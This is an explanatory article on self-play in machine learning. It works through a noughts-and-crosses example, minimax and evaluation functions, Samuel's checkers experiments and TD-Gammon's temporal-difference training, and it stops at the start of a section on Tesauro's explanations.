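# Self-play as machine self-improvement, from Samuel's checkers program to AlphaZero

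## How a program can improve by playing against itself

Self-play is a method of machine learning in which a program improves by competing against itself. The program plays both sides of a game, the rules determine who won, and a learning procedure changes the program so that it plays more like the winner. The method goes back to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that practised this way, and it produced AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as learning by playing against copies or past versions of oneself. Newer systems write their own mathematics or programming problems and then try to solve them, and Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers,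 count this as self-play too. Here, self-play has this wider sense of training in which a program's opponents, or the tasks it practises on, come from the program itself or from copies of it.

### The loop, worked by hand

One round of self-play has four steps:

1. The current version of the program plays games against itself.
2. The rules score each game.
3. A learning procedure adjusts the program towards the play that won.
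4. The adjusted program starts the next round, again on both sides of the board.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is simple enough to follow self-play on paper. Suppose the program consists only of a table that lists the result X can expect from each position: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. The rules fix the numbers for finished games, and every unfinished position starts at 0.5, which is a guess. The program picks the move that leads to the highest number on X's turn and the lowest on O's turn. It breaks ties by taking the first of the tied squares in reading order.

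To keep things short, let two games start from this position, with X to move:

```
X  .  .
X  O  O
O  .  X
```

O threatens to complete the diagonal from bottom left to top right. In the first game, all three of X's possible moves lead to positions valued at 0.5, so X takes the first free square, top middle. O then plays top right, because completing the diagonal gives a position valued at 0, the lowest available, and wins.

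The program then learns by working backwards from the end of the game, moving each entry halfway towards the entry for the position that came next. The position after X's blunder drops from 0.5 to 0.25, halfway to 0. The starting position then drops from 0.5 to 0.375, halfway to 0.25. In symbols, V(s) becomes V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)], where s′ is the position that followed s and α is the step size, here one half. This is a simple case of temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an earlier prediction towards a later, better-informed one.

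In the second game, top middle is worth 0.25 to X and the other two squares are still worth 0.5. X therefore takes top right, which blocks the diagonal. O takes top middle, X fills the last square, and the game is a draw.

| Position | Before game 1 | After game 1 | After game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| X has taken top middle | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| X has taken top right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
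| X has taken bottom middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The program learned to block without being told to. The value of the starting position has also begun to rise again, as it should, because best play from there ends in a draw. The first game had lowered it because of a mistake that X can avoid. The program found the block this quickly partly by luck. With a different rule for ties, X might have tried bottom middle next, lost again, and blocked only in the third game. Real learning programs adjust their values in smaller steps, because one game is weak evidence. They also make occasional random moves, because otherwise they can settle on the first move that does not lose and never test a better one.

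### Evaluation functions, look-ahead and policies

A table works here because noughts and crosses has only 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives these figures and puts chess at about 10⁴⁷ positions and Go at about 10¹⁷⁰. No computer could store a table that large. Even if one could, the learner would visit only a tiny fraction of the positions, and nearly every position in a serious game would still have its starting guess.

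Programs for larger games instead use an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that scores how good any position is for one side, even if the program has never seen that position. The classic chess formula comes from Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). It gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and subtracted Black's total from White's. It also included smaller terms, such as 0.1 for each extra legal move and a deduction of 0.5 for each weak pawn, though Shannon admitted that those two weights were rough guesses. The general form is a weighted sum, h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + …, where each f measures one feature of the position s and each c sets how much that feature counts.

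With such a function, the program learns by changing the weights. Adjusting one weight changes the value of every position that shares the corresponding feature. Experience in one game therefore carries over to positions the program has never seen, but a correction that improves the evaluation of one position can make the evaluation of another worse.

An evaluation function on its own plays badly, because it takes no account of what happens next. Shannon's example is an exchange of queens. Just after White's capture the formula puts White nine points ahead; a move later Black has recaptured and the lead has gone. Programs therefore combine evaluation with look-ahead search, which works out possible moves and replies before choosing a move. The basic version is minimax. Say White has two moves, Black has two replies to each, and the evaluation function gives the four resulting positions these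 values for White:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | +3 (Black overlooks the recapture) | −6 (Black takes the queen) | −6 |
| Quiet pawn move | 0 (Black defends) | +1 (Black loses a pawn) | 0 |

Minimax assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so it scores each of White's moves by the lowest value among Black's replies. White then chooses the move with the highest score, which is 0, and does not capture the knight, even though the capture could lead to the largest value in the table. A deeper search alternates between minimums and maximums in the same way at each level. It cannot continue to the end of a chess game because there are too many possible lines of play, about 10¹²⁰ by Shannon's estimate, with around 30 legal moves per position. The program therefore stops after a few moves and applies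 the evaluation function to the positions it has reached.

Plaat remarks that minimax is already a kind of self-play, since the program picks the opponent's replies by the same method as its own moves. But the search doesn't make the program any stronger. To train the program, self-play has to feed the result back into the evaluation function.

Some programs also learn a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible move in a given position. In the noughts-and-crosses position above, a good policy would put nearly all the probability on top right. The program can use the policy to search mainly the likelier moves and skip most of the tree.

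### Deciding who won, and who is stronger

In the example, the program learns entirely from the outcome signal, the result used for training, which was first a loss for X and then a draw. The verifier is whatever decides that outcome without human judgment. For noughts and crosses, it can be a few lines of code that check for three in a row. For mathematics it can be a proof checker, and for programming a machine that runs the code against tests. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for mechanisms guaranteed to be sound, and "judge" for evaluators that are themselves trained or prompted models. The distinction matters in practice because a system that trains against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

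The outcome of a board game is a reliable signal, but it carries little information. When X loses a game of tic-tac-toe, the result doesn't identify top middle as the blunder. The learning rule has to divide credit and blame among the moves, usually over a great many games.

Noughts and crosses, chess and Go are all zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the two sides' scores always add up to zero. This is why one table could serve both X and O. It also means that two copies of a program cannot both raise their scores by helping each other.

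Researchers measure progress by playing different versions of a program against one another and rating them on the Elo scale, a system from tournament chess that predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. This is about 75% for a 200-point gap and about 91% for a 400-point gap. Because ratings are relative, they can be compared only between players from the same pool of opponents.

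That last condition is awkward for self-play, where the pool may consist of the program's own earlier versions. Beating an earlier version is not always progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always shows rock loses to a version that always shows paper, which loses to one that always shows scissors, which loses to rock, so after three "improvements" the program is back where it began. Games with such cycles are called non-transitive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that plain self-play, in which the learner always plays its latest version, is effective in transitive games but can cycle in non-transitive ones.

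### Why this counts as self-improvement

People used to improve game programs by hand. According to Plaat, the team behind Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, spent years refining its evaluation function. Programs can also learn from records of expert games. But Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argue in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data are often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even good data may limit how strong the program becomes.

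Self-play needs no human examples. Each version of the program gives the next one new training games and a stronger opponent, and the two effects compound. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how each round improves the Go program slightly, the improved program plays better games against itself, and those games train a more accurate network.

The opponent matters as much as the data, because a player learns little from opponents who are much stronger or much weaker. A beginner who plays only grandmasters, for example, loses every game and learns little about which moves were less bad. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that picks opponents from a pool, weighting each by x(1 − x), where x is the learner's chance of winning. The weight peaks at 0.25 for an even match and falls to 0.09 when the learner wins nine times in ten. A program that plays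 an exact copy of itself gets a nearly even match without the formula. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, which describes simulated robots that learned to wrestle and to tackle, likewise says that the environment "is always the right difficulty for an AI to improve".

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) tested the idea directly in a card game in which players race to shed their hands. It trained one type of learner in three ways, then had it play against a fixed strategy named Smart. The learner won 32.5% of games after training against its current self, 28.8% after training against saved older versions, and 29.9% after training against Smart alone. Training against its current self thus prepared it for Smart slightly better than training against Smart did. The differences are a few percentage points in a single card game, so they offer only limited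 support for the explanation.

Self-play in these programs changes only some of their parts. In the noughts-and-crosses example, the numbers in the table changed, but the update formula, the step size, the goal of winning and the table itself stayed as a person had chosen them. In the large systems, millions of network weights change, while the learning rule, the goal and usually the design of the program stay as the researchers left them. Self-play in board games is therefore what Chen and colleagues call bounded improvement, which works against a fixed external evaluator. In open-ended improvement, a system also rewrites the criteria or the machinery by which it improves.

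### Two senses of "durable", and a claim to test

Self-play may be a durable method. Samuel's program adjusted the weights of a formula on a 1950s computer, and AlphaZero trained a deep neural network on specialised chips, yet the four steps of the loop are recognisable in both. If so, the question is why the method has outlasted changes in hardware and learning technique.

Self-play's gains could also be durable within a single run, if they build up over many rounds so that even the thousandth adds something. The method's history doesn't show whether this happens, because a method could stay in use for seventy years and still stall early in every run.

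A common explanation for the successes of self-play is that it works only where the rules are fixed and the outcomes are quick to obtain and easy to check. Shannon chose chess in 1950 partly because both the allowed moves and the goal are "sharply defined". Fixed rules let a program generate its own games without waiting on the outside world. Outcomes must be quick to obtain because the program plays so many games. If a referee needed ten minutes to judge each one, a million games would take 19 years without a break.

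Chen and colleagues find that, in recent work, self-training succeeds where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they cannot. This correlation across papers from 2024 to 2026 does not prove that self-play works only with fixed rules and outcomes that are easy to check. One case of sustained self-play with outcomes that are hard to determine or open to dispute would refute that claim. A program that went wrong despite fixed rules and a perfect verifier would not refute it, because the claim is only that these conditions are necessary.

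## Samuel's checkers program, 1952 to 1967

Arthur Samuel, an electrical engineer at IBM, had a checkers program running in 1952 and by 1955 had a version that learned. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) begins with his criteria for a task on which to study machine learning. The task should have a definite goal, which in checkers is to leave the opponent without a legal move. Its rules should be definite and known. Samuel noted that games meet this requirement and many economically important problems do not. A machine might in principle work out the rules for itself, but he thought that complication could wait.

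He also wanted a task that nobody could solve by calculation alone. Exploring every line of play in checkers would take 10²¹ centuries at three billion moves a second. Samuel further required an intermediate goal (in checkers, having more pieces than the opponent) that pointed towards the final one, some existing expertise to test the program against, and a public that knew the game well enough to follow its play. His criteria therefore included human knowledge as well as fixed rules and a checkable outcome. He did not require quick outcomes, though slow play on his machines later limited what he could do.

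Each side in checkers starts with twelve men, which move diagonally forwards and capture by jumping. A man that reaches the far row becomes a king and can also move backwards. Samuel's program chose moves by minimax, and its evaluation function was a weighted sum of features. It usually looked at least three plies (moves by one side) ahead and went further while captures were pending, up to 20 plies. On an IBM 704 it took about 30 seconds per move.

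### Rote learning

Samuel had the program use the simplest way to learn from play, which is to store the positions it met, each with the score its look-ahead had produced.

Suppose the program always searches three plies ahead. The score it stores for a position then comes from applying the evaluation function to the board three plies later. In another game, a search may reach that same position at the end of its own three plies. The program then uses the stored score, which already reflects a three-ply search, instead of applying the evaluation function. If that score determines the choice of move, the program has in effect looked six plies ahead while searching only three. It stores the position it started from with this six-ply score, which a later search can extend to nine.

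Early versions had trouble finishing games. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so every move led to a stored win and the scores did not distinguish quick wins from slow ones. Samuel fixed this by shrinking each score slightly for every ply it was passed back up the search tree, so that the program chose the shortest route when winning and the longest when losing. He also had the program delete stored positions that grew too old. A position's age increased steadily but was halved each time the position was used.

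The program built up its memory from games against itself, games against people (several of them masters) and published games. When Samuel wrote the paper, the memory held about 53,000 positions. The program played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel called it "a rather better-than-average novice, but definitely not … an expert". He estimated that a significantly better middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions, which would take an inordinate amount of machine time.

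The program stored each position with a look-ahead score, which was an estimate from its own formula. Samuel had chosen the formula's four terms by trying several versions on published games and keeping the one that agreed best with the masters' moves. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* says instead that the program recorded whether each position eventually led to a win or a loss, but the 1959 paper describes no such step.

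### Learning by generalization

Samuel's other method, which he called learning by generalization, changed the evaluation function. He listed 38 candidate terms for it, such as mobility, control of the centre and threats to capture. The program used 16 of them at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. It had to learn which terms mattered, how much, and whether each helped or hurt the side that had it.

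Samuel's program learned from a quantity he called delta. On its turn, the program scored the board with a formula and saved the result. After its move and the opponent's reply, it scored the new board by look-ahead. Delta was the new score minus the saved one. A positive delta suggested that the earlier position was better than the formula had indicated. A negative delta suggested that the position was worse, or that the program had then chosen a bad move. This method was an early form of temporal-difference learning.

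Where a modern program would add a fraction of delta to the coefficients, Samuel's kept a running correlation for each term and, in most cases, used only the sign of delta to update it. The correlation moved 1/N of the way towards +1 if the term's contribution to the saved score had the same sign as delta, and 1/N of the way towards −1 if the signs differed. N started at 16 and rose with use to at most 256. The term with the highest correlation received a fixed maximum coefficient. A term whose correlation was between n and n + 1 times smaller than the highest received a coefficient 2ⁿ times smaller than the maximum.

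This example of an update uses invented numbers and only two terms, mobility with a coefficient of 64 and centre control with a coefficient of 16. The sides have equal pieces, and the program has two more available moves than its opponent but controls one fewer central square. It saves a score of 2 × 64 − 1 × 16 = 112. A turn later, look-ahead gives a score of 160, so delta is 160 − 112 = +48.

| Term | Contribution to saved score | Same sign as delta? | Correlation (N = 16) | Coefficient |
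|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | +128 | Yes | 0.40 → 0.4375 | 64 → 64 |
| Centre control | −16 | No | 0.20 → 0.125 | 16 → 8 |

Before the update, mobility's correlation was twice that of centre control, so its coefficient was 2² = 4 times as large. After the update, the ratio is 3.5, which rounds down to 3, so the coefficient is 2³ = 8 times as large. With the new coefficients, the program would score the original position at 128 − 8 = 120, which is closer to 160. If a term's correlation fell below zero, its coefficient would change sign, and the program would start counting that feature against itself.

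The coefficients in the real program varied far more, and apparently more steeply than this rule predicts. After 42 games of Samuel's later tests, the leading term, which combined mobility and centre control, had a correlation of 0.45 and a coefficient of 2¹⁸. The twelfth term had a correlation of 0.10 and a coefficient of 2⁴, about 16,000 times smaller.

The program also replaced some of its active terms. After every move, it marked the active term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top. The program could therefore choose among Samuel's terms but could not invent new ones.

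### The term that Samuel fixed by hand

This method is somewhat circular, because the program uses its evaluation function to check that same function. Samuel recognised the difficulty and answered that look-ahead makes up for a crude formula, because even a rough score can show which side has gained over several moves. He aimed to make the score of the current board match the score at the end of the most likely line of play. If the program could do this perfectly, scoring a position would be as good as searching to the end of the game.

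In a footnote, Samuel conceded that this argument contains a fallacy. The program could make its earlier and later scores match by keeping only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Delta would then always be zero, so the program would make no further corrections to the formula, even though the formula would be useless for choosing a move.

To prevent this, Samuel included one further term, the piece advantage, which the program could not alter or drop. It compared the two sides' material, counting a king as one and a half men. Captures changed this term, so delta could not stay at zero, and the other terms gained or lost weight according to whether they had correctly indicated the change beforehand. Much of what the program learned was probably how to anticipate winning and losing pieces. Samuel reinforced this by doubling the correction whenever the piece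 balance had changed.

Samuel noted that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning could only make it better at that game. He therefore described the term as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the task.

The noughts-and-crosses program needed no such term, because finished games had fixed values and learning spread those values back to earlier positions. Samuel's program made some use of the end of the game. It tested separately for positions in which one side could not move, and it quadrupled the correction when delta indicated an almost certain win or loss. But most moves in checkers come long before the end, and for those the program relied on a person's knowledge that pieces are worth having instead of an outcome signal.

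### Alpha and Beta

Samuel first tried to make the program generalize while it played both sides with one formula, but he reported that these attempts were relatively unsuccessful. He then split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after each of its moves, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game.

At the end of a game, a separate part of the program determined whether Alpha or Beta had won or, if the game was unfinished, which was ahead. If Alpha had won or was ahead, Beta received a copy of Alpha's formula. Otherwise, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks, the program set the coefficient of the leading term in Alpha's formula to zero, on the assumption that Alpha's learning had gone wrong.

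Samuel meant this to be drastic. He thought of learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lower peaks. A program that makes only small improvements gets stuck on any lower peak it reaches, because every small step from there leads downhill. Removing the most important term in its formula moves the program to another part of the landscape. Samuel could also restore an earlier formula by hand.

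Delta guided Alpha's learning from move to move, while wins and losses determined only which formula served as the opponent and when Alpha's own formula needed a drastic change. AlphaGo Zero later used a related test to decide when a new network should replace the old one.

### Two series of 28 games

Samuel started the first series with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weight. Alpha won 16 games and lost 12.

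| Games | Alpha won–lost | Changes among the leading terms | Quality of play, as Samuel reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3–4 | At least 14 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6–1 | At least 8 | Steadily better, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5–2 | 8 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2–5 | At least 4 | Approaching "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha had one of its worst records in the last seven games, when its play was at its best. Beta inherited Alpha's improvements, so Alpha faced stronger opposition over time, and Samuel expected it to win less often. He therefore also needed to measure its play against amateurs and published games.

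The learning was also erratic. At least 20 different terms held the largest coefficient at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel had already dealt with several instabilities while building the program. At first, the program compared the new look-ahead score with a score saved before the latest change to the formula. This caused oscillations, which he likened to those of an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop, so the program had to score the board again after each change. A new term could also reach a correlation of +1 or −1 after one move, so Samuel had the program treat each new term as if it had already been used for several moves with a correlation of zero.

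After the first series, Samuel found further faults. Beta's blunders often made the position better than Alpha's formula had predicted, and the program wrongly credited the formula. Samuel made the corrections for a positive delta milder. If the saved score had been positive, the program now adjusted only the terms that had lowered that score, so in the worked example only centre control would change. The program was also bringing in new terms too quickly, and they rose to the top on too little evidence, so he cut their rate from one every eight moves to one every 32.

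Samuel had made the program ignore small values of delta so that it would not react to noise, but this caused another fault: spectacular moves earned credit that belonged to the quiet moves that had prepared them. He then had the program keep an earlier position until delta grew large enough to count, and correct the formula for that position. This reduced the problem, though he warned that credit could now go to a position too early in the sequence. Finally, he had Beta adopt Alpha's formula only after Alpha had won a majority of games, since a single win might be luck.

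In the second series of 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and its learning was much steadier, though perhaps slower to start. Samuel pointed out that the scores of the two series are not strictly comparable. Beta adopted Alpha's formula less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled the copying for some of the tests. Alpha may therefore have won more games simply because Beta's formula was out of date.

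This program's strengths were nearly the opposite of the rote learner's. It played the middle game well, but its openings were weak and unconventional. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, a standard ending. Samuel nonetheless concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who had programmed it. He later admitted that he was "not a very good checker player", so this was a low standard. He did not claim that the learning was fully stable or that it would find the best coefficients.

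### Learning from masters instead

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that the generalization method had soon reached a plateau. He attributed this to the list of terms, because people had written it and were poor at the task. Even the best players in the world, whom he had consulted, could not put most of what they knew into words. He saw barely any improvement when he lengthened the list from 10 terms to 15, and none beyond 20.

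Another weakness of the formula was that it simply added its terms together. Control of the back row, for example, earned the same number of points in every position, although it matters more in some than in others. Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, proposed a way around this, which Samuel developed as signature tables. A signature table has a separate entry for every combination of values of a small group of features, so the program can learn that two features together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. Five features that can each be −1, 0 or +1 have 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

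The version that Samuel tested most fully fed 27 features into nine tables with 105 entries each. Three further tables combined the results in groups of three, and a last table combined those into a score. He kept a separate set of tables for each of six phases of the game, so he had nearly 10,000 entries to fill.

Playing games produced data far too slowly for this, since the program made only about one move a minute. But checkers had a large library of published master games, and Samuel put about 250,000 positions from it on magnetic tape. The program could study these at 300 to 600 moves a minute because it needed little or no look-ahead. At 300 moves a minute the whole tape takes 14 hours, compared with almost six months at one move a minute.

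The program kept two totals, A and D, for each signature, or combination of features, that a legal move could produce. If there were n alternatives to the master's move in a position, the program added n to A for the signature that the master's move produced, and 1 to D for the signature of each rejected move. The value of a signature was C = (A − D)/(A + D). If a signature resulted once from a master's choice among nine legal moves and four times from rejected moves, then A is 8, D is 4 and C is about 0.33.

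This method imitates experts and doesn't use self-play. Samuel said he chose it because the masters' games represented the best play from the start, and because each master's move showed directly what the program should prefer, without the "unreliable techniques" that the earlier program used to assign credit. He knew that the master's move was not always the only good one, and relied on the number of examples to even this out.

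Samuel measured progress by how highly the program ranked the master's move among the legal ones, on a scale where +1 means the master's move always came first. The old weighted sum levelled off at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves, while the signature tables reached 0.48 after about 173,000. In a test on 895 moves, the tables, without looking ahead, ranked the master's move first 38% of the time and first or second 64%.

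Samuel had also improved the search, mainly with alpha-beta pruning, which skips any branch that cannot affect the final choice. In his example with eight moves per position, a search ten plies deep needs about a billion evaluations without pruning and 66,000 with it, if the program considers the best moves first.

The program still could not outplay masters. In a draft epilogue from 1980, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel wrote that his hopes for the signature tables "were never realized". Even players below master level found basic limitations in the program and led it into positions where it played very badly. Agreeing with masters on positions that masters reach had not prepared it for opponents who steered the game into other positions.

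### The Nealey game and the matches against champions

The program owes much of its fame to a single game. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, whom IBM's publicity described as a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the development of the later checkers program Chinook, re-examined the game in a 1997 book, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces his account. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and he had not played in any of the leading tournaments.

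Both players made mistakes in the game. According to Chinook's analysis, it was level until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he took the last man off his back row and gave the program a free king. Nine moves later the program weakened its own back row. In his notes, Samuel called this a master stroke that made the win certain, but Chinook's analysis showed that it was a blunder. Nealey could then have drawn, but he missed the chance. He said afterwards that he had not met such competition in an endgame since 1954.

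The rematch is better evidence of the program's strength because it was longer, with six games played by mail over more than five months. Nealey won one and drew the other five, a respectable result for the program against someone who would soon be state champion.

The program did worse against stronger players. Samuel recorded that in 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games against it by mail and drew a hurried game over the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, beat later versions twice. According to the University of Alberta page, the program lost all eight games against Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, in 1966. The two accounts may describe different occasions, but neither includes a win for the program.

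These matches are also limited evidence about self-play. In the games against Hellman that Samuel recorded, the program used coefficients derived from about 150,000 moves in published games. IBM states that the program played thousands of games against itself before meeting Nealey, but the self-play experiments that Samuel described in detail in 1959 ran to a few dozen games. In those experiments, a program improved from very bad play to somewhat above average, with a good deal of help from Samuel.

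The stronger version of the story has been hard to correct. An encyclopedia entry, *Samuel's Checkers Player*, still says the program beat one of America's best players of the time. Many people came to believe that computers had solved checkers, and researchers largely stopped working on the game for 25 years. In 1992 Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's research council why it had refused to fund his work on checkers. The man first asked whether Samuel hadn't solved that game thirty years earlier.

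## TD-Gammon, and why its method did not carry over to chess and Go

Samuel's checkers program could reweight the features on his list but not add to it, and it needed a fixed term for material to keep its learning on course. About thirty years later, Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, tried to do without the list and the fixed term. His *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself, starting with random moves and learning only from the results of its games.

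Backgammon is a race in which two players each move 15 checkers along a track of 24 spaces, in opposite directions, as far as two dice allow. The first to take all of their checkers off the board wins. A checker alone on a space goes back to the start if an opposing checker lands there. Two or more checkers on a space are safe and block the opponent. If the loser has not yet taken off any checkers, the win is called a gammon and counts double.

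Deep look-ahead is of little use in backgammon. Two dice can fall in 21 different ways, with about 20 legal moves for each, so a search must consider some 400 possibilities at every ply, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A backgammon program therefore has to judge positions well with little search. Programmers had tried to code that judgment by hand or have programs learn it from expert games. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

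### The network and TD(λ)

TD-Gammon's evaluation function is a neural network. Boyan (1992), who built a similar system to check Tesauro's results, reports in *Modular Neural Networks for Learning Context-Dependent Game Strategies* that its input was 198 numbers recording how many checkers each side has on each space, how many are out of play, and whose turn it is. These numbers feed a layer of hidden units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output units do the same with the hidden units' values. The squashing lets the worth of one feature depend on another, which Samuel's weighted sum could not do.

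The network has four outputs, which estimate the chances that White wins a single game, White wins a gammon, Black wins a single game and Black wins a gammon. Tesauro left out triple wins, which are rare. A gammon counts double, so if the outputs are 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10, the position is worth 0.45 + 2 × 0.15 − 0.30 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.25 points to White. To choose a move, the program scores the position after each legal move for the roll and picks the best one for the side whose turn it is. The same network plays both sides.

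The network learns by TD(λ), a form of temporal-difference learning that Richard Sutton published in 1988. For a single output, the rule is:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1, 2, …, t

- w(t) is the list of all the network's weights at step t, where one step is one side's move.
- Y(t) is the network's prediction for the position at step t.
- α is the learning rate, a small constant that sets the size of each change.
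- k runs over the positions of the game so far.
- ∇Y(k), the gradient, lists how much the prediction for position k would change if each weight rose slightly.
- λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how strongly a new error corrects the predictions for earlier positions.

The difference in square brackets corresponds to Samuel's delta. When the game ends, the actual result z replaces the next prediction in this difference. The program has four outputs, so it calculates the change for each and adds the changes together.

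Suppose that a short game passes through three positions, that the network gives White chances of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70, and that White wins, so z = 1. The successive differences are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. Each position receives its own difference plus the later ones, which shrink by a factor of λ for every step back:

| Position | Prediction | Difference that follows | Correction with λ = 0 | Correction with λ = 0.7 |
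|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.49 × 0.30 = 0.302 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.36 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

These figures assume that the predictions stay fixed during the game, whereas the real program changes its weights after every move. The rule then multiplies each correction by α and the gradient. In a simple table of values with α = 0.1, the first entry would rise from 0.50 to 0.505 with λ = 0 and to about 0.530 with λ = 0.7. With λ = 0, the win does not affect the first position's value in this game. It can affect that value only in later games, after the values of the positions that follow have risen.

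A high λ makes the result of a game affect the values of earlier positions faster, but it also makes those values more sensitive to luck. Boyan repeats an example of Sutton's in which a game reaches an unfamiliar position, then one that the program already rates as losing nine times in ten, and the program wins by luck. With λ = 1, the unfamiliar position gets credit for the win, whereas with λ = 0 its value correctly moves towards that of the bad position. Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, used λ = 0.7 and α = 0.1 after some tuning. Boyan's replication worked with λ = 0, so the exact value of λ was probably not critical.

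### From random moves to the level of Neurogammon

Tesauro had little reason to expect success. A game between decent players lasts 50 to 60 steps, but a game between two random networks can take several thousand, and the only feedback is who won at the end. The proofs that temporal-difference learning settles on good predictions did not cover this kind of network. The network also chose its own moves, which changed the results it was learning to predict, so it could settle on predictions that were accurate for its own bad play.

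Within a few thousand games, the network learned to hit exposed checkers, protect its own and build blocks. It learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands of games. The best network of this kind had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation.

Tesauro tested the network against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that human beginners beat about 40% of the time and experts about 75%. The network won about 1% of games before training and 66.2% afterwards. It also split a 10,000-game match evenly with Neurogammon, even though Neurogammon had expert examples and hand-made features and the new network had only the raw board.

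A closer comparison used the same network design and raw input and changed only the training data. Networks trained on more than 15,000 positions from expert play won at most 59.4% of their games against Gammontool, and the best of them lost to the best self-taught network by 45% to 55% over 10,000 games. Tesauro suggested that a program that imitates experts gets into complicated positions it cannot handle, while one that learns from its own play at least learns to handle the positions its own style produces. Samuel's signature tables had a similar problem.

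The network also learned features on its own. One hidden unit responded to which side was ahead in the race, and another to the chances of a successful attack. Larger networks kept improving for longer and ended up stronger. Networks with up to 10 hidden units needed about 50,000 games to reach their best level, while one with 20 needed about 100,000 and one with 40 about 200,000.

Tesauro then gave the network Neurogammon's hand-made features as well as the raw board. With 80 hidden units, more than 25,000 weights and over 300,000 games of training, it won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. Every numbered version of TD-Gammon used these features, so none of them learned from the rules alone, unlike the earlier network that equalled Neurogammon.

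### Matches against champions, and a change in human play

Tesauro reports three sets of games against leading players:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.025 |

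Robertie and Magriel were former world champions. In the last session Robertie trailed until the final game. Version 2.0 had trained for much longer than 1.0 and also had a two-ply search, so the improvement did not come from self-play alone.

These are small samples for a game with dice. Players can double the stakes during a game, and one gammon at doubled stakes is worth four points, more than the margin of the last session. (TD-Gammon did not learn when to double; Tesauro fed its estimates into a formula from the 1970s.) The experts' analyses are stronger evidence of the program's skill. Kit Woolsey, one of the highest-rated players in the world, went through dozens of its games and concluded that its positional judgment was "far better than mine". He and Robertie both found it weaker in technical endings.

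TD-Gammon also changed how people open the game. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed on a valuable space in the hope of securing it next turn. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which the program rated "splitting" the two rearmost checkers above slotting. The analysis used rollouts, in which the program played out each option thousands of times with different dice. Because TD-Gammon made all the moves in these rollouts, the results could have reflected its errors. But a few leading players tried splitting in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

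### Tesauro's explanations

Tesauro thought a full understanding of this success was still far off, but he offered several partial explanations, most of which concern backgammon more than the learning rule.

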